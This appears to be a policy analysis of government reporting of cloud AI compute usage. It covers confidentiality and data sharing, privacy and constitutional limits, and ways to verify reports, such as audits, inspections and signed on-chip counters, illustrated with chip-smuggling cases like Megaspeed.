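A promise of confidentiality to a company mostly restricts what the public can see. Under the Export Control Reform Act, officials must pass on relevant information to other agencies that enforce export controls. They can share licensing and enforcement information with the rest of the federal government case by case. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that the previous export law's confidentiality clause likewise did not stop the Commerce Department from sharing information with law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

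The Defense Production Act is less clear about sharing, but it requires the president to make sure that no other agency already has adequate data before the government demands more. This gives agencies a reason to share reports, since companies might otherwise have to file the same figures several times.

Companies that handle certain chemicals already report to the US government under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Confidentiality of information*, the U.S. Code provision on their data, requires disclosure to other federal agencies for enforcing that law "or any other law". Under a similar clause, a usage report collected to enforce export controls could be used in a tax or antitrust case.

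The chemical rules are more useful as a model for courtrooms. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, enforcement hearings are closed unless the judge finds good cause to open them, and the parties can ask the judge to restrict access to business secrets in the record. In ordinary lawsuits, a rival might demand the provider's records, but a federal judge can let only the rival's outside lawyers read them.

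Congress can get the reports fairly easily. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee can request any information collected under export-control law, including individual reports. The committee can't release confidential information unless the full committee determines that withholding it is against the national interest. The Government Accountability Office may also see the information but can pass confidential material only to Congress. In practice, confidentiality depends heavily on committees' self-discipline, since the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate.

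### Sharing with foreign governments

On December 1, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Without the list, Malaysian officials can't easily check whether someone has shipped the chips on to another country.

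American exporters' customs filings probably contain many of the names. But the Code of Federal Regulations generally bars giving those filings to foreign governments, although the Secretary of Commerce can lift their confidentiality in the national interest. Johari's officials want the names partly to create records in what the newspaper calls a "public registry". If outsiders can read that registry, any list the United States sent would soon stop being confidential.

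A U.S. Code provision on investment abroad suggests a workable limit on sharing usage reports with other governments. It lets the Secretary in charge share information with an ally or partner government only as far as national security requires, and subject to confidentiality rules. An agreement on usage reports should also forbid the receiving government to pass the data on without the sender's consent. Some governments own shares in AI or cloud companies, so they might also have a commercial use for a competitor's figures.

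### Industry's objections

Malaysia also has trouble getting information from domestic companies. Its trade ministry had no details of data centers' Chinese customers when the November rule took effect. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Tan called for a secure, confidential reporting channel to let the authorities identify the affected sites without exposing commercially sensitive information.

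Confidentiality agreements often allow disclosures that the law requires, so an operator is safer reporting under a legal duty, like the one Malaysia plans, than answering an informal request. But a legal duty doesn't protect the data once it is sent, so Tan's channel would need rules on who could read the reports.

A customer that fears U.S. officials will read about its projects has a reason to move to a foreign provider, which adds to industry's earlier warnings about losing business abroad. But Microsoft and OpenAI supported know-your-customer rules in 2023, according to Semafor, though Microsoft acknowledged that who should collect and keep the customer data was still unclear. Support from the largest companies is weak evidence that the rules protect everyone, because these companies can afford lawyers and are more likely to collect data on a small rival than to have a small rival collect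 data on them.

### How the European Union treats the same information

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including those in developers' reports on their largest models. Authorities may ask only for strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can exchange confidential information with non-EU regulators that have signed agreements guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it considers a "systemic risk", so the public can learn which models these are without seeing the developers' compute estimates.

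The EU's equivalent of the Freedom of Information Act is a 2001 regulation on access to documents. EU institutions must refuse a request if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. This gives journalists more arguments than *Argus Leader* does. They can argue, for example, that releasing four-year-old figures would do no harm, or that the public interest outweighs the harm. Companies have less certainty because they can't predict how an institution or court will weigh the public interest.

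### How a published total can leak

Governments could avoid most of these disputes by publishing only totals, but totals can also reveal individual companies' figures. Suppose a region has three providers. In one month, provider A rents out 400 million accelerator-hours, B 250 million and C 30 million, and the government publishes the total of 680 million.

B subtracts its own 250 million hours from the total and learns that A and C together had 430 million, which is already within 8 percent of A's true figure. If B also knows that C has only about 50,000 chips, it can work out that C had at most 36 million hours in a 30-day month, so A had between 394 million and 430 million.

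Statistical agencies have dealt with this problem for decades, because a single factory can make up most of an industry in a small county. They commonly use three kinds of rule to decide whether to suppress a figure:

- A minimum-count rule requires a certain number of contributors, often three. The example passes. With only two, each could calculate the other's figure exactly.
- A dominance rule suppresses a total if the largest few contributors make up too much of it. A and B have 96 percent of the hours, so a limit of 85 percent for the top two would block publication.
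- A p-percent rule suppresses a total if one contributor could estimate another's figure to within p percent. The biggest threat is usually the second-largest contributor's estimate of the largest. B can get within 7.5 percent of A, so the total fails if p is 10.

Agencies often keep the exact value of p secret, because it would help a contributor narrow its estimate.

Suppressing one number isn't always enough. If the agency hides the 680 million but publishes a national total of 2,000 million and figures of 900 million and 420 million for the other two regions, anyone can recover the hidden figure by subtraction. The agency has to hide a second region's figure, even if that figure would be safe to publish by itself.

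A national total would reveal little about any one provider. Ramzanali gives Amazon 31 percent of worldwide cloud revenue and Microsoft 24 percent. If accelerator-hours were divided the same way, Microsoft could subtract its own hours from the total and learn only that Amazon had at most 76 percent, which it already knew. Breaking down the total is riskier, because a figure for Google's TPUs, for example, would mostly describe Google.

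The agency has to apply the rules to customers as well as providers, because one laboratory might account for 70 percent of the hours in a total drawn from ten providers. It should also be careful with monthly changes, since a sudden jump in a stable total may reflect one company's new training run. Publishing the figures after a one-year delay and rounding them heavily would remove much of the risk of exposing individual companies.

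### Hackers and insiders

None of these rules would prevent theft of the reports. In 2016, hackers broke into the system through which companies file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission and copied earnings reports that were not yet public. The commission later accused a group of traders of making at least $4.1 million from them. The information was valuable because the thieves had it early, and recent usage reports would be valuable for the same reason.

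In 2006, attackers working through Chinese servers broke into BIS's network, and the agency had to replace hundreds of computers. The Commerce Department said it had no evidence that they had stolen data, but the attack suggests that foreign governments might want to read an export-control agency's files.

Officials with authorized access can also leak the reports. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, gave a reporter a large number of banks' suspicious-activity reports, and a court sentenced her to six months in prison in 2021. An agency can make such leaks harder by recording every search and limiting how many files one person can download. It can also replace customers' names with codes and let only a few officials see the key. Codes work less well for the largest customers, because anyone who follows the industry can guess who is using 100,000 chips.

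### Different access for different readers

The agency that collects the reports needs the most detail. Access for other readers can depend on a specific need. The table shows one way to do this, combining the existing American rules with some of the stricter conditions above.

| Reader | What it could see | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting agency | Monthly totals for large customers | Named staff only; a record of every search |
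| Other federal agencies | Reports on a particular customer | A written reason linked to the purpose of the reporting law |
| Police and courts | Records about a particular customer | Legal authority for that customer; closed hearings for trade secrets |
| Congressional committees | Totals; company figures on formal request | A full committee decision before any release |
| Allied governments | Reports on customers or sites in their country | A confidentiality agreement; no onward sharing without consent |
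| Approved researchers | Coded records in a secure room | Staff check the results before they leave |
| Public | Delayed national and large regional totals | Suppression rules |

The researchers' row follows the practice of the US Census Bureau, which lets approved outsiders study confidential business records if they swear to protect them. Researchers currently have no more right to individual export-control reports than other members of the public.

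Outsiders can also contribute information without seeing any reports. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's comment on the September 2024 draft, *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, suggested a voluntary channel for company staff and third parties. The Future of Life Institute's comment, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed a confidential channel for workers at AI companies. An employee who knew about an unreported cluster could tell BIS without seeing competitors' figures.

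Customers also need a way to object to disclosure. Before releasing business information under the Freedom of Information Act, federal agencies usually notify the company that submitted it. For a usage report, that would be the cloud provider, which may have little reason to protect a customer's secrets, especially if the customer is a rival. A reporting law should require the agency to notify the customer as well and give it time to object before releasing its figures.

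## What limits do privacy and constitutional law set?

Even if an agency kept every report secret, a customer might object to the agency having the information at all. American courts would probably reject that objection to reports of monthly accelerator-hours, but take it seriously if officials wanted the customer's encrypted data. Lu (2025) reaches roughly this conclusion in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. Most of her argument concerns the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires the police to get a warrant from a judge.

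### When does a provider act for the government?

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government but not companies acting on their own. If an engineer finds evidence of a crime while repairing a server and gives it to the police, the engineer hasn't conducted a search under the Amendment. But a company that searches mainly to help the government becomes the government's agent, and the same limits apply to it. Lu notes that the Supreme Court has given no clear test for when a company becomes an agent, and that lower courts use several.

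Most recent cases involve images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report the images they find, but not to look for them. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that Google, which scanned files voluntarily, was not a government agent. In 2021, another appeals court accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had a business reason for scanning. Lu argues that the January 2024 draft would not have made cloud providers government agents either, because they would have reported only training runs they knew about.

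This seems too generous to the draft. BIS defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and each year providers would have had to describe their tools for detecting reportable runs, so they couldn't easily have chosen to have none. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated some drug tests by private railroads as government searches even though the rule only permitted them. The government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results.

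The question matters mainly for workload classification. A provider that runs a classifier because the law requires it is much more exposed to legal challenge than one that looks up a customer's bill, since the bill is the provider's own record. Lu adds that the big cloud companies have given no public sign of examining the models their customers train, so they would struggle to claim that they were already doing so before the law required it.

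Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a customer's file that software has flagged but no employee has looked at.

### Do customers have a right to privacy in usage records?

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators used subpoenas to get a suspected bootlegger's checks and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records, even though federal law required the banks to keep them. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialed from his home phone.

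Lu puts usage logs and the amount of computing a customer buys in the same category, because providers use them for routine business. She thinks encrypted content is different and compares it to the contents of a locked briefcase. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a right to privacy, any more than writing in a foreign language can. Lu sides with those who reply that anyone can learn a language but nobody can guess a good encryption key. A customer using confidential computing can also make the simpler argument that it never disclosed the content to the provider.

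*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained a robbery suspect's past locations from his phone company without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, because the records gave a detailed history of his movements and living without a phone is difficult.

In June 2026, after Lu's article came out, the Supreme Court extended this protection to just two hours of location data stored by Google (*Chatrie v. United States*, 2026). In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) interpret the decision as setting a two-part test based on how sensitive the data are and whether the customer shared them so that the company could use them.

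Monthly accelerator-hours fit both parts of the test poorly. They reveal little about anyone's private life, and customers want the provider to count them correctly because their bills depend on it. Stored code and training data fit much better. *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, points out that the Court compared location data to emails and documents stored online. That comparison wasn't needed to decide the case, but it supports Lu's view of encrypted content.

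### When would usage data resemble the records in *Carpenter*?

In Carpenter v. United States, the phone company had recorded Carpenter's location about 101 times a day. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes nine readings a second from each GPU, or 777,600 a day, but the number of readings matters less than what they reveal about a person.

If a researcher rents one GPU and works on it interactively, second-by-second readings would show when she starts and stops work and which days she takes off. Readings from a company's 10,000 chips mix the work of hundreds of people with jobs that run overnight, so they wouldn't show much about anyone's life, though they could reveal the company's methods.

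The closest case on frequent readings involves electricity meters in Naperville, Illinois, that recorded each home's power use every 15 minutes. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that collecting these readings was a search, because they could show what people were doing at home. The court allowed the program because the city used the data to run its electricity grid, not to investigate crime. It warned that it might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. A company with 10,000 chips would have a weaker privacy claim, because a data center isn't a home.

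Another appeals court approved a much more detailed reporting requirement in 2022. Los Angeles required scooter rental companies to report where every scooter was, and the court held that riders had no expectation of privacy because they had knowingly given their location to the companies. The case is a good parallel for rented chips, but it predates *Chatrie* and might be decided differently today.

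Usage reports probably start to resemble the records in *Carpenter* when they include roughly hourly data about one person's account. A reporting threshold of a million H100-hours a month would exclude nearly all individuals' accounts. Reaching it would take about 1,400 chips running constantly and cost around $1.8 million a month, which few individuals can afford.

The internet addresses and access times in the January 2024 draft are a bigger concern. An address often reveals roughly where a person is, so a few years of these records could show where a customer lived and traveled. Lu reports that several appeals courts have found no expectation of privacy in internet addresses, but those rulings also predate *Chatrie*. The government doesn't need the addresses to measure compute, so it could leave them out of routine reports.

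Asking for shorter samples might not remove the need for a warrant. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a small amount of protected data needs no warrant. If a court held that chip readings are protected, investigators would probably need a warrant even for the 30-second samples that a provider might keep for a year.

### Can the government demand regular reports without suspicion?

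*Miller* and *Smith* each involved one suspect, whereas a reporting rule covers many customers who aren't suspects. The best precedent for such a rule is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld banks' duty to report cash transactions above $10,000. But the Court didn't decide whether those reports violated customers' rights, because none of the customers who sued claimed to have made such transactions. Two justices in the majority added that a significant extension of the reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions.

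Companies have Fourth Amendment rights, but weaker ones than individuals. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand reports from salt producers. It held that a demand is generally acceptable if the agency has authority to make it, the demand isn't too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant.

Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the inspection rule violated the Fourth Amendment because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records.

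A few "closely regulated" industries, such as gun dealing and mining, have less protection from government inspections. Cloud computing probably isn't one of them, so BIS should give a provider time to challenge any demand to inspect its logs.

It's less clear how *Patel* applies to monthly reports. New York City passed a law requiring Airbnb and similar companies to send the city details of their hosts and bookings every month. In 2019, a federal judge blocked the law, partly because it demanded so many records without any suspicion or prior review. The city later agreed to a narrower version. A monthly report on 50 very large cloud customers looks more like the bank reports in *Shultz*, while a list of every foreign account would look more like New York's law.

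The Stored Communications Act may be a bigger obstacle to usage reporting than the Constitution. It limits what providers may tell the government about their customers, and it covers companies that sell computer processing to the public, which seems to include GPU rental. Congress could create an exception for usage reports, but BIS can't on its own, so a reporting duty passed by Congress would be legally safer than an agency rule.

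### Do terms of service count as consent?

Officials don't need a warrant if the customer voluntarily agrees to the search. Lu finds courts divided on whether accepting a company's terms of service counts as agreeing. One federal judge held that a OneDrive user consented by accepting terms that let Microsoft access his files. But an appeals court held that an internet company's contractual right to look at a customer's emails didn't remove the customer's right to privacy. Another judge considered how clearly the terms warned users that the company would help the police.

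Lu found that the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data, and that none says the provider will actively monitor content for law enforcement. She concludes that these terms may not be enough to establish consent.

Providers could add a clearer consent clause. Lu's objection that most people scroll past the terms is weak for a laboratory whose lawyers spend weeks negotiating a contract. A stronger objection is that consent might not be voluntary if the law forced every provider to include the same clause. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court gave little weight to a user's decision to turn on location tracking, partly because Google had not explained how often it would record his location or that it might give the data to the government. A reporting law shouldn't rely on consent for anything more sensitive than billing records.

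### Can a reporting duty violate free speech?

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts, as long as the requirement isn't unjustified or too burdensome. Lu thinks a report that a customer used a certain number of chips for three weeks would easily meet this standard.

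She is more worried about requiring a provider to judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks, as the January 2024 draft might have done. The provider may not be able to see the model, and its answer would be partly an opinion. A 2024 appeals decision supports this distinction between facts and opinions. California had required social networks to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation, and the court blocked that part of the law because it made companies take positions on contested political questions. A reporting rule based on chip counts and billing would avoid this problem.

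Lu also argues that forcing a provider to build a backdoor into its encryption would be compelled speech. Courts have recognized some computer code as speech, and encryption reflects what providers tell customers about privacy. This issue came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI unlocked the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

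This is the least convincing part of Lu's argument. In the main cases she relies on, the government was restricting academics who wanted to publish encryption code. Software that a provider runs inside its own data center communicates much less to anyone. A 1994 law still requires phone companies to design their networks so that police with legal authority can tap calls. The privacy of customers' data is a stronger argument against a backdoor than the provider's right not to write code.

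### When does European privacy law apply?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, so it generally doesn't apply to a company's monthly accelerator-hours. It does apply to:

- a student's or freelancer's use of chips rented in their own name;
- the name and email address of the employee who manages a company's account;
- logs showing which engineer started which job;
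- ownership records that name individual shareholders.

Replacing customers' names with codes may not be enough to take a report outside EU data protection law. The EU's highest court held in 2016 that an IP address can be personal data if an organization has a legal way to find out who used it. In 2025, the court accepted that coded data might not be personal for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone from it. An agency that can order the provider to reveal the names would struggle to argue that it is such a recipient.

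Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company that collects personal data for one purpose can't use it for an incompatible one. Providers collect usage data mainly for billing and maintenance, so a report to an AI regulator would probably need its own legal basis. An EU or national law can provide one if the reporting duty is necessary and proportionate to an aim such as public security. The test is whether the reports would help, whether a less intrusive report would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. For example, a ministry that only wants national statistics doesn't need customer names, while a regulator looking for undeclared training runs needs the names of large customers but not their engineers' login times.

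Latvia's tax authority asked a classified-ads website for monthly details about people selling cars, with no end date. In 2022, the EU court held that such requests can be lawful, but only for data the authority needs for a specific purpose and only for as long as strictly necessary. A standing duty to report personal data about cloud customers would face the same limits. The court's rejection of blanket data retention in *Digital Rights Ireland* also supports these limits.

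American reporting rules create a further problem because, under the GDPR, a legal duty justifies using personal data only if it comes from EU or member-state law. The January 2024 draft would have required American providers to send the US government payment details and IP addresses for some European customers. Allison and Triolo (2024) warned in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that privacy activists could use such rules to challenge data transfers between the EU and the United States. The EU's top court had already struck down two transfer arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because of American surveillance, but a lower EU court upheld the current one in 2025.

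### Mission creep

Critics expect a reporting system for a few giant customers to spread to ordinary people. Muffett, in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, a blog post responding to an essay of the same title, expects laws that limit how much computing power people may have at home. No existing American rule comes close to that, but the worry isn't absurd, because the draft treaty against superintelligence would require every cluster of more than 16 H100s to be registered.

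Thresholds can also reach more people without a change in the law. If chips doubled in speed every two years, the November 2026 threshold, which equals about 758 H100s, would equal about 24 of the newest chips after ten years. Inflation has had a similar effect on the banks' $10,000 threshold.

Governments may also find new uses for the data. An agency might collect reports to look for dangerous AI and later search them for signs of tax evasion or for companies working with a political opponent. Even if officials respected the original purpose, their successors could misuse the database.

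Supporters of reporting answer that the law can set limits in advance. Lu recommends restricting both the information governments can request and who has to provide it, citing *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), the essay Muffett objected to. Congress could also ban other uses of the information, raise the reporting threshold as chips get faster, and make the reporting duty expire unless it votes to renew it.

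These limits would help, but supporters may want to loosen them by lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Critics are therefore right to doubt that today's threshold will last. An expiry date would at least force supporters to defend a lower threshold publicly.

### Researchers and foreign users

Lu notes that the January 2024 draft gave social engineering and generating misinformation as examples of malicious activity. A university group training a model to study propaganda could worry that its cloud provider would report it. The group might choose a safer topic instead, and no one would know what research the rule had prevented.

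Groups that pool donations to train open models could also object that the draft asked for customers' payment details. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to report their major donors to the state. Officials had rarely used the reports to start investigations, and the state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential forms online. A government that collected usage reports but rarely read them would have a weak defense if donors brought a similar case.

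The usual reply, that reporting would affect very few researchers, is a good one at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a run that large costs far more than a typical university group can spend. It is not a good reply at the executive order's much lower threshold for biological models.

Foreign users have less legal protection. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. It's unclear how this applies to foreigners' data on American servers, but a customer in Paris would probably have a weaker case than one in Chicago. The January 2024 draft covered only foreign customers, the people least able to challenge it. Allison and Triolo report that French AI experts warned President Macron about the plan's effects on privacy and trade secrets.

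Allison and Triolo also say, in the plan's favor, that it would initially have covered only a handful of foreign companies. They suggest that developers could instead report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. American cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had filed its notice. This would send much less foreign data to Washington, but each government would depend more on developers' honesty.

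### Pressure to weaken encryption

To find out what a customer was running under confidential computing, a government could ask providers to keep a copy of the customer's encryption keys or to stop offering the feature to large customers. Either would expose the data to hackers as well as officials. Britain reportedly made a similar demand in early 2025, when it ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted iCloud backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users.

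Supporters can reply that a government has no reason to weaken encryption if it wants only to know how many accelerator-hours customers use. A reporting law could also explicitly exempt providers from decrypting anything or changing their security. The 1994 wiretap law similarly excuses phone companies from decrypting messages if they don't have the key.

Lu acknowledges that such a clause may make the reports less useful, because regulators would receive less information. If a customer used confidential computing and claimed to be running a chatbot, the regulator couldn't check that claim by reading the data. It would have to rely on the customer's explanation and on whatever the provider could measure from outside.

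## How can a government check the reports without seeing customers' work?

A usage report can contain a false figure, such as 30 million accelerator-hours for a customer that used 50 million, or leave out a customer, another provider or a whole data center. An auditor who suspects a false figure can compare the report with the underlying records. The auditor needs evidence from elsewhere to find an omission, because there is no entry in the report to check.

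Baker and colleagues make a similar division for international agreements. They also treat hidden data centers and unexplained use at known data centers as separate problems.

As a basic check at a known site, a government can compare the reported hours with the total available. A site with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. If the provider reports 9 million for customers and 2 million for idle or broken machines, it still has to explain 3.4 million. At 40 percent utilization, those missing hours are enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

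*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "compute accounting". It warns that the totals may not match even if everyone is honest, because developers often repeat some operations to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. Counting chip hours avoids this problem because repeated operations also take up chip time.

### How use goes unreported

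The simplest way for a customer to stay out of the reports is to use several providers and remain below the reporting threshold at each. The customer then goes unreported even though every provider has been truthful.

Splitting a training run this way is hard because the links between sites are slow. Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. But by the usual rule of thumb, training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26, so these examples don't show that a leading run could be split. Inference is much easier to divide, since separate copies of a model don't need to communicate.

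Resellers can hide who is using the chips, and a customer can rent through several companies it secretly owns. A company that buys chips and installs them in its own building has no cloud provider to report it.

Avellar and Grunewald propose sharing information to catch such customers. This could resemble the system American banks use when they suspect money laundering. But cloud companies may be reluctant to show competitors their customer lists, which is one reason to consider the cryptographic methods below.

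### Shenzhen University's rented chips

In August 2024, Reuters reported that Shenzhen University, a public university in China, had paid about $28,000 for access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through an Amazon Web Services account supplied by an intermediary company. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* points out that the case became known only because journalists searched through Chinese procurement documents, and argues that cloud providers should have to verify their customers and report them.

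The case supports identity checks more than usage reports. At $1.80 an hour, $28,000 buys about 15,600 H100-hours, or 758 H100s for less than a day. This is far too little to trigger a report under any threshold aimed at large customers. An identity check might have revealed the university, but only if the intermediary had to name its own customer. The rental also seems to have been legal, since BIS advised at the time that remote computing was outside its regulations.

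Searching procurement papers works for public universities, which have to publish them. A private company that rents chips usually publishes nothing.

### The allegations about Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is much larger, but the central allegations are unproven. In *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov traces the company to an offshore unit that the Chinese gaming and cloud firm 7Road created in Singapore in 2023. A related company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia chips and technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*.

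Press reports have alleged that Megaspeed helped send restricted chips to China and, separately, that the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies used them remotely. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran chips in the state of Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Remote use may have been legal at the time, depending on the details.

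The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) said that investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement, dated November 17, 2026, announced no charges. Later that month, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

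Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties* quotes its December 2025 statement that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it within six months and found no evidence of illegal chip transfers or other violations. Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor* reports that in November 2026 the company said its business was lawful and that it had hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation.

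An inspector can confirm that every chip is in its rack and still not know who is using the chips remotely. Malaysia doesn't require data centers to disclose their end users. Malaysia's ministry visited data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but said the visits were regular monitoring and did not mean it had cleared the company, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

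A usage report naming Speedmatrix's customers would have addressed the allegation about remote use, if Speedmatrix named them truthfully. It would have been less helpful for finding smuggled chips, because they would have stopped appearing in the totals.

The landlords were poorly placed to help. YTL Power, which owns the Johor site, said it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity. It called reports that its data centers had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". Another landlord, DayOne, cut ties with Speedmatrix after the blacklisting, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

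### Sales and import records

Sales records help trace a chip that someone has already found. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported, based on serial numbers in Chinese documents, that a server system with 72 restricted Nvidia chips was in a Shanghai data center. The server's manufacturer, Gigabyte, matched the numbers to a shipment to a Malaysian customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

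Records are less useful for detecting that a chip has gone missing. Gigabyte said it had the required export permits and signed agreements against diversion, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), but the server still reportedly reached Shanghai.

A government can at least use import records to estimate how much use to expect. If the $4.8 billion of equipment cost $40,000 per chip, it would include 120,000 chips, which could supply up to 86 million accelerator-hours a month. If the buyer reported only 30 million, officials would have good reason to ask where the other chips were. They might be in storage, or the buyer might have sold them.

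Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low because companies can forge papers and hide behind complicated ownership structures. They think the checks would work mainly against people with low to moderate sophistication.

### Power use

The hardware website Tom's Hardware called it "virtually impossible" to determine the number of accelerators from power use alone, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Suppose a site draws 10 megawatts, of which 2.3 go to cooling and electrical losses. The remaining 7.7 megawatts could supply:

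- about 6,000 H100s at full load;
- about 12,000 H100s that draw half as much on average;
- about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, each more than twice as fast;
- ordinary servers with no accelerators at all.

Power readings are more useful for testing a specific claim. If a provider said half its chips were idle all month but the site drew as much power as it would at full load, the provider would have to explain the difference.

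Officials would need meter readings because electricity bills can be misleading. Malaysia, for example, plans to charge data centers for capacity that they reserve but don't use. Ansari mentions infrared imaging as a way to find undeclared sites. It can detect a data center's heat but wouldn't show what was inside.

### Inspections

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective at showing where chips are, but describe an alleged attempt to fool one. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men connected to the server company Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

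Inspectors can make this harder by checking that the machines work. A stronger test is to have a running chip prove its identity with the secret key its manufacturer built in.

Inspectors can test a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 5 percent of a site's chips are missing, a random sample of 60 serial numbers has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent are missing, the chance falls to about 45 percent. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest choosing chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This saves the inspectors a trip, though embassy staff would have to learn to recognise fakes.

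To check who uses the chips, an inspector could also choose 20 racks without warning, ask which customer has each one at that moment, and later compare the answers with the monthly report. This would reveal customers' names but none of their code or data.

### Audits and whistleblowers

The audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose rely on allocation logs and billing records. Both come from the provider, so a determined provider could falsify them together.

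Payment records give an auditor more independent evidence. A customer with 5 million reported hours at $1.80 each should have paid $9 million. If the bank statements show $20 million, the report may omit more than half of the customer's use. Discounts and free credits complicate the comparison, but the auditor can ask to see the contract.

BIS has limited staff, so Avellar and Grunewald propose letting it accredit private auditors. No such system exists yet. If providers chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be less thorough.

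Employees can reveal things that don't appear in any log, such as a customer's real owner or an undeclared cluster. Hiding a customer with 20,000 chips probably requires help from sales staff, accountants and engineers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs fairly simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A lack of tips is therefore weak evidence that the reports are complete.

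### Signed counters on the chip

If a government doesn't trust the provider's figures, the chips could count their own work:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and gives the government the matching public key.
2. A protected counter on the chip adds up the operations that the chip performs.
3. Once a month, the government sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip returns its total and the random number, signed with its secret key.
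5. The government checks the signature and subtracts the previous month's total.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old answer. An H100 that runs for 30 days at 40 percent utilization would add about 10^21 FLOP to its counter, and the government would learn nothing else about the work. If the government had a list of all the chips, it could also notice when one stopped answering. It would still need the provider's records to know which customer had used each chip.

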